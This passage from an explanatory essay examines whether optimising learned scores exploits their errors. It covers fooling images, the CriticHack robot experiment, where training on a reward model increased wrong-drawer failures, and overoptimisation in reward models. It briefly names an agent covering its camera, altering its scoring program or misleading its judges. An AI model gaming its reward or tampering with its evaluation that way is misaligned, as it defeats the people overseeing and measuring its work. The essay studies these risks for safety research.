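and answers "larger sphere" if the result is above 1. Half the α's are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so they average 0.8. A random point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so it scores about 0.8 on the smaller sphere and 1.35 on the larger one, and the network gets both right. But a point on the smaller sphere that uses only the coordinates with an α of 1.2 scores 1.2, and the network gets it wrong. With hundreds of coordinates, random sampling would practically never produce such a point. A search for the highest score on the smaller sphere goes straight to one.

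The number of plans a system compares also matters. Suppose the score overrates one plan in 10,000 so badly that the plan outranks every good one. A system that compares ten plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares 100,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. Small errors are less dangerous. If plans' true values and the errors both followed bell curves of the same width, about half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage would be real, and a wider search would still find better plans.

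### The highest-scoring cat

Davis also cites the researcher Katja Grace's hopeful observation that image generators readily produce realistic faces. They don't leave out the nostrils, as a programmer writing rules for faces might, so perhaps a system that learned human values from data wouldn't leave out anything vital either. But a generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the picture that a face detector scores highest. Davis worries about using a score that is nearly always right on natural inputs to drive an enormous search through unnatural ones.

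One proposal is that a system optimising a learned concept of a good outcome might never run into the errors that an adversary finds. Someone who makes an adversarial perturbation searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong, while the system searches only for the highest score. The proposed test is to check whether people also see a cat in the image that a classifier scores highest as a cat. If they do, the outcome that scores highest under a learned concept of value might be good too.

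Ordinary networks fail this test when the search is unrestricted. Plain gradient ascent produces mostly noise, and Nguyen and colleagues found fooling images while hoping for recognisable ones, so a search can produce fooling images even when nobody intends to fool the network. Regularisers can produce recognisable objects, as can building the picture from coarse to fine, as in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. But when Fel and colleagues loosened the constraints, their images scored higher and looked less like photographs. Adversarially trained networks do better, so the result depends on the network as well as the search.

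Networks and people agree much more when the choice is among real members of a category. In *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domańska (2025) developed three methods for finding the examples that a network treats as most and least typical of an everyday category. They applied these methods to 42 networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The paper reports that the networks' results agreed with one another to a significant degree and largely matched people's judgments of what is typical.

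This is encouraging for a system that chooses among ordinary options. It is weak evidence about an unrestricted search, because a network can rank dogs much as people do and still score some pattern of noise higher than any dog.

### Agents that don't maximise a score

Some alignment researchers reply that searching for the highest possible score is a bad design, and that an intelligent agent doesn't have to work that way. An agent that wants its goldfish detector to give the highest possible score has a reason to hold a printed fooling image in front of the camera. An agent that wants goldfish in a pond might use the same detector to check on its progress, but it would reject the print-out because it can predict that no fish will result. It can compare a few plans and avoid kinds of plan that are likely to mislead it, without scoring every possible plan. These researchers think it is hopeless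 to build an evaluator that withstands a clever system searching for its flaws, so developers should avoid building systems that have a reason to search for them.

The reply seems right that planning doesn't require maximising an evaluator's output, but some of the problem remains. The first agent also relies on a learned idea of a goldfish, so it could still be fooled by an image that someone else had made. Developers want AI systems to find solutions that no person has thought of, which favours wider searches. The two agents would also be hard to tell apart on ordinary tasks, since both would stock the pond with fish.

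Training can also search for inputs that exploit an evaluator's errors, whatever the finished agent's goals. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that a system is more likely to exploit an evaluator whose output directly provides its training signal. The risk is lower if the system's training goal is largely independent of the evaluator, for example when developers use the evaluator only to inspect the system.

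### Whether robust training can close the gap

Another reply is that better training could remove the errors. Davis traces this disagreement to a 2018 exchange between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, which powerful systems could find, and he didn't think more computing power alone would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every perturbed picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both.

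Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes chosen to fool a robust network also changed people's answers. This suggests that the network's categories had moved closer to people's. But even on small pictures, the most robust networks in Bunzel's comparison made many errors under attack.

A commenter on the essay argues that adversarial training is harder to apply to plans than to pictures, because it needs a list of permitted changes and a correct label for each changed input. Researchers can assume that a tiny change to a picture leaves its label the same. Nobody has a similar rule for plans, where a small change can matter a great deal, and a system that acts in the world isn't limited to small changes. Asking people to judge each unusual plan would be slow, and people can be fooled too. Other researchers doubt that adversarial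 training will be enough even for vision, because it removes errors a few at a time from an enormous space. Some of them still see vision as the right place to start, since it is a smaller problem with clear tests.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Reward models allow a more direct test than classifiers do. A reward model is a network that scores behaviour, and developers train a second system to raise its score. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that judge a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The main one, Robometer, receives eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded.

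In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Luo and colleagues trained its controller in simulation to raise Robometer's score, using 5,040 attempts per training run. They used the simulator's records, which Robometer does not receive, to check what the robot did. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer further open and did not open the middle one. For comparison, they trained other controllers on the simulator's own measure of whether the task was complete.

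| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer, other objects put back | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

Before training, 17.2 per cent of attempts succeeded and 14.1 per cent were wrong-object failures. The controllers behaved similarly on a physical robot, with 120 attempts for each type of training. Wrong-object failures made up 24.2 per cent of attempts after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's measure. The true difference could plausibly be from 4 to 25 percentage points.

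A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the success rate went up and Robometer looked accurate, scoring a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer did barely better than chance, scoring the success higher only 54 per cent of the time.

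Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards a high score but penalises departures from the controller's original behaviour. If π₀(τ) is the original probability of an attempt τ, r(τ) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible controller makes the attempt with a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's overall average was 0.32, and it gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so both should become more common. The next table applies the formula to these figures, treating all attempts with the same outcome as if they had the same score, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures.

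| Penalty β | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Wrong-object failures eventually disappear in this calculation only because successes score slightly higher. Real scores vary within each outcome, so strong optimisation favours whichever outcome has the highest individual scores. In a more restricted experiment, an optimiser could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the controller. With one optimisation method, it concentrated on the patterns that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-object failures then dominated, and the success rate fell.

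They also used the rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. They predicted that, in one of three arrangements, Robometer would encourage the robot to stack the decoy. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

To fix this, they copied the simulator's state after each attempt, put every object not named in the instruction back where it had started, and had Robometer score the new pictures. The robot then gained nothing by moving the wrong drawer. In the arrangement where the decoy had been a problem, wrong stacks disappeared and successes rose from 19 to 82 per cent. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object moved failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

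The experiment supports the argument's central claim, since training on a learned score made an unwanted outcome more common. But that outcome was an ordinary mistake that predated the training. The robot already opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven, and Robometer already misjudged those attempts. The failure is therefore closer to the hummingbird feeder than to a patch of noise. Developers can find such errors in advance by checking how the reward model scores the original controller's failures, though this check would miss a failure that appears only during training.

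### When the true score falls

With Robometer, the success rate usually rose along with the errors. In other cases, further optimisation makes the intended result worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. As a system trained on a different, imperfect reward model moved further from its original behaviour, its gold score rose and then fell.

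*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models trained to satisfy lists of written criteria. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always make the results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. The ranking is still correct, so choosing the top answer from a larger number does no harm. Whether optimisation does harm depends on whether the errors favour behaviour it can reach.

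### Pixels and plans

A program that generates an image can set every pixel to any value. A robot can change its camera's image only by moving things, which rules out most patterns of noise, somewhat as a regulariser does. But a capable agent might also do things that setting pixels doesn't allow, such as covering the camera, altering the program that computes its score or misleading the people who judge its work. Evidence from images can't show how likely an agent is to do any of these.

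A trained classifier is also a fixed function with no goals, and it can't notice that a picture is strange and ask someone about it. An agent might be able to, and people could correct it or continue its training as it works. How much this helps depends on whether people notice the errors in time, and in the drawer task the rising success rate would have made them harder to spot.

The cat logit is also an odd proxy for a learned concept of what is good. Training rewards a classifier for telling cats from other classes, not for giving better examples of cats higher scores. The fact that noise can get the highest cat scores is therefore weak evidence about a model trained to rank outcomes from worse to better. However, Robometer was trained on comparisons between robots' attempts, and it still scored the wrong drawer almost as high as the right one.
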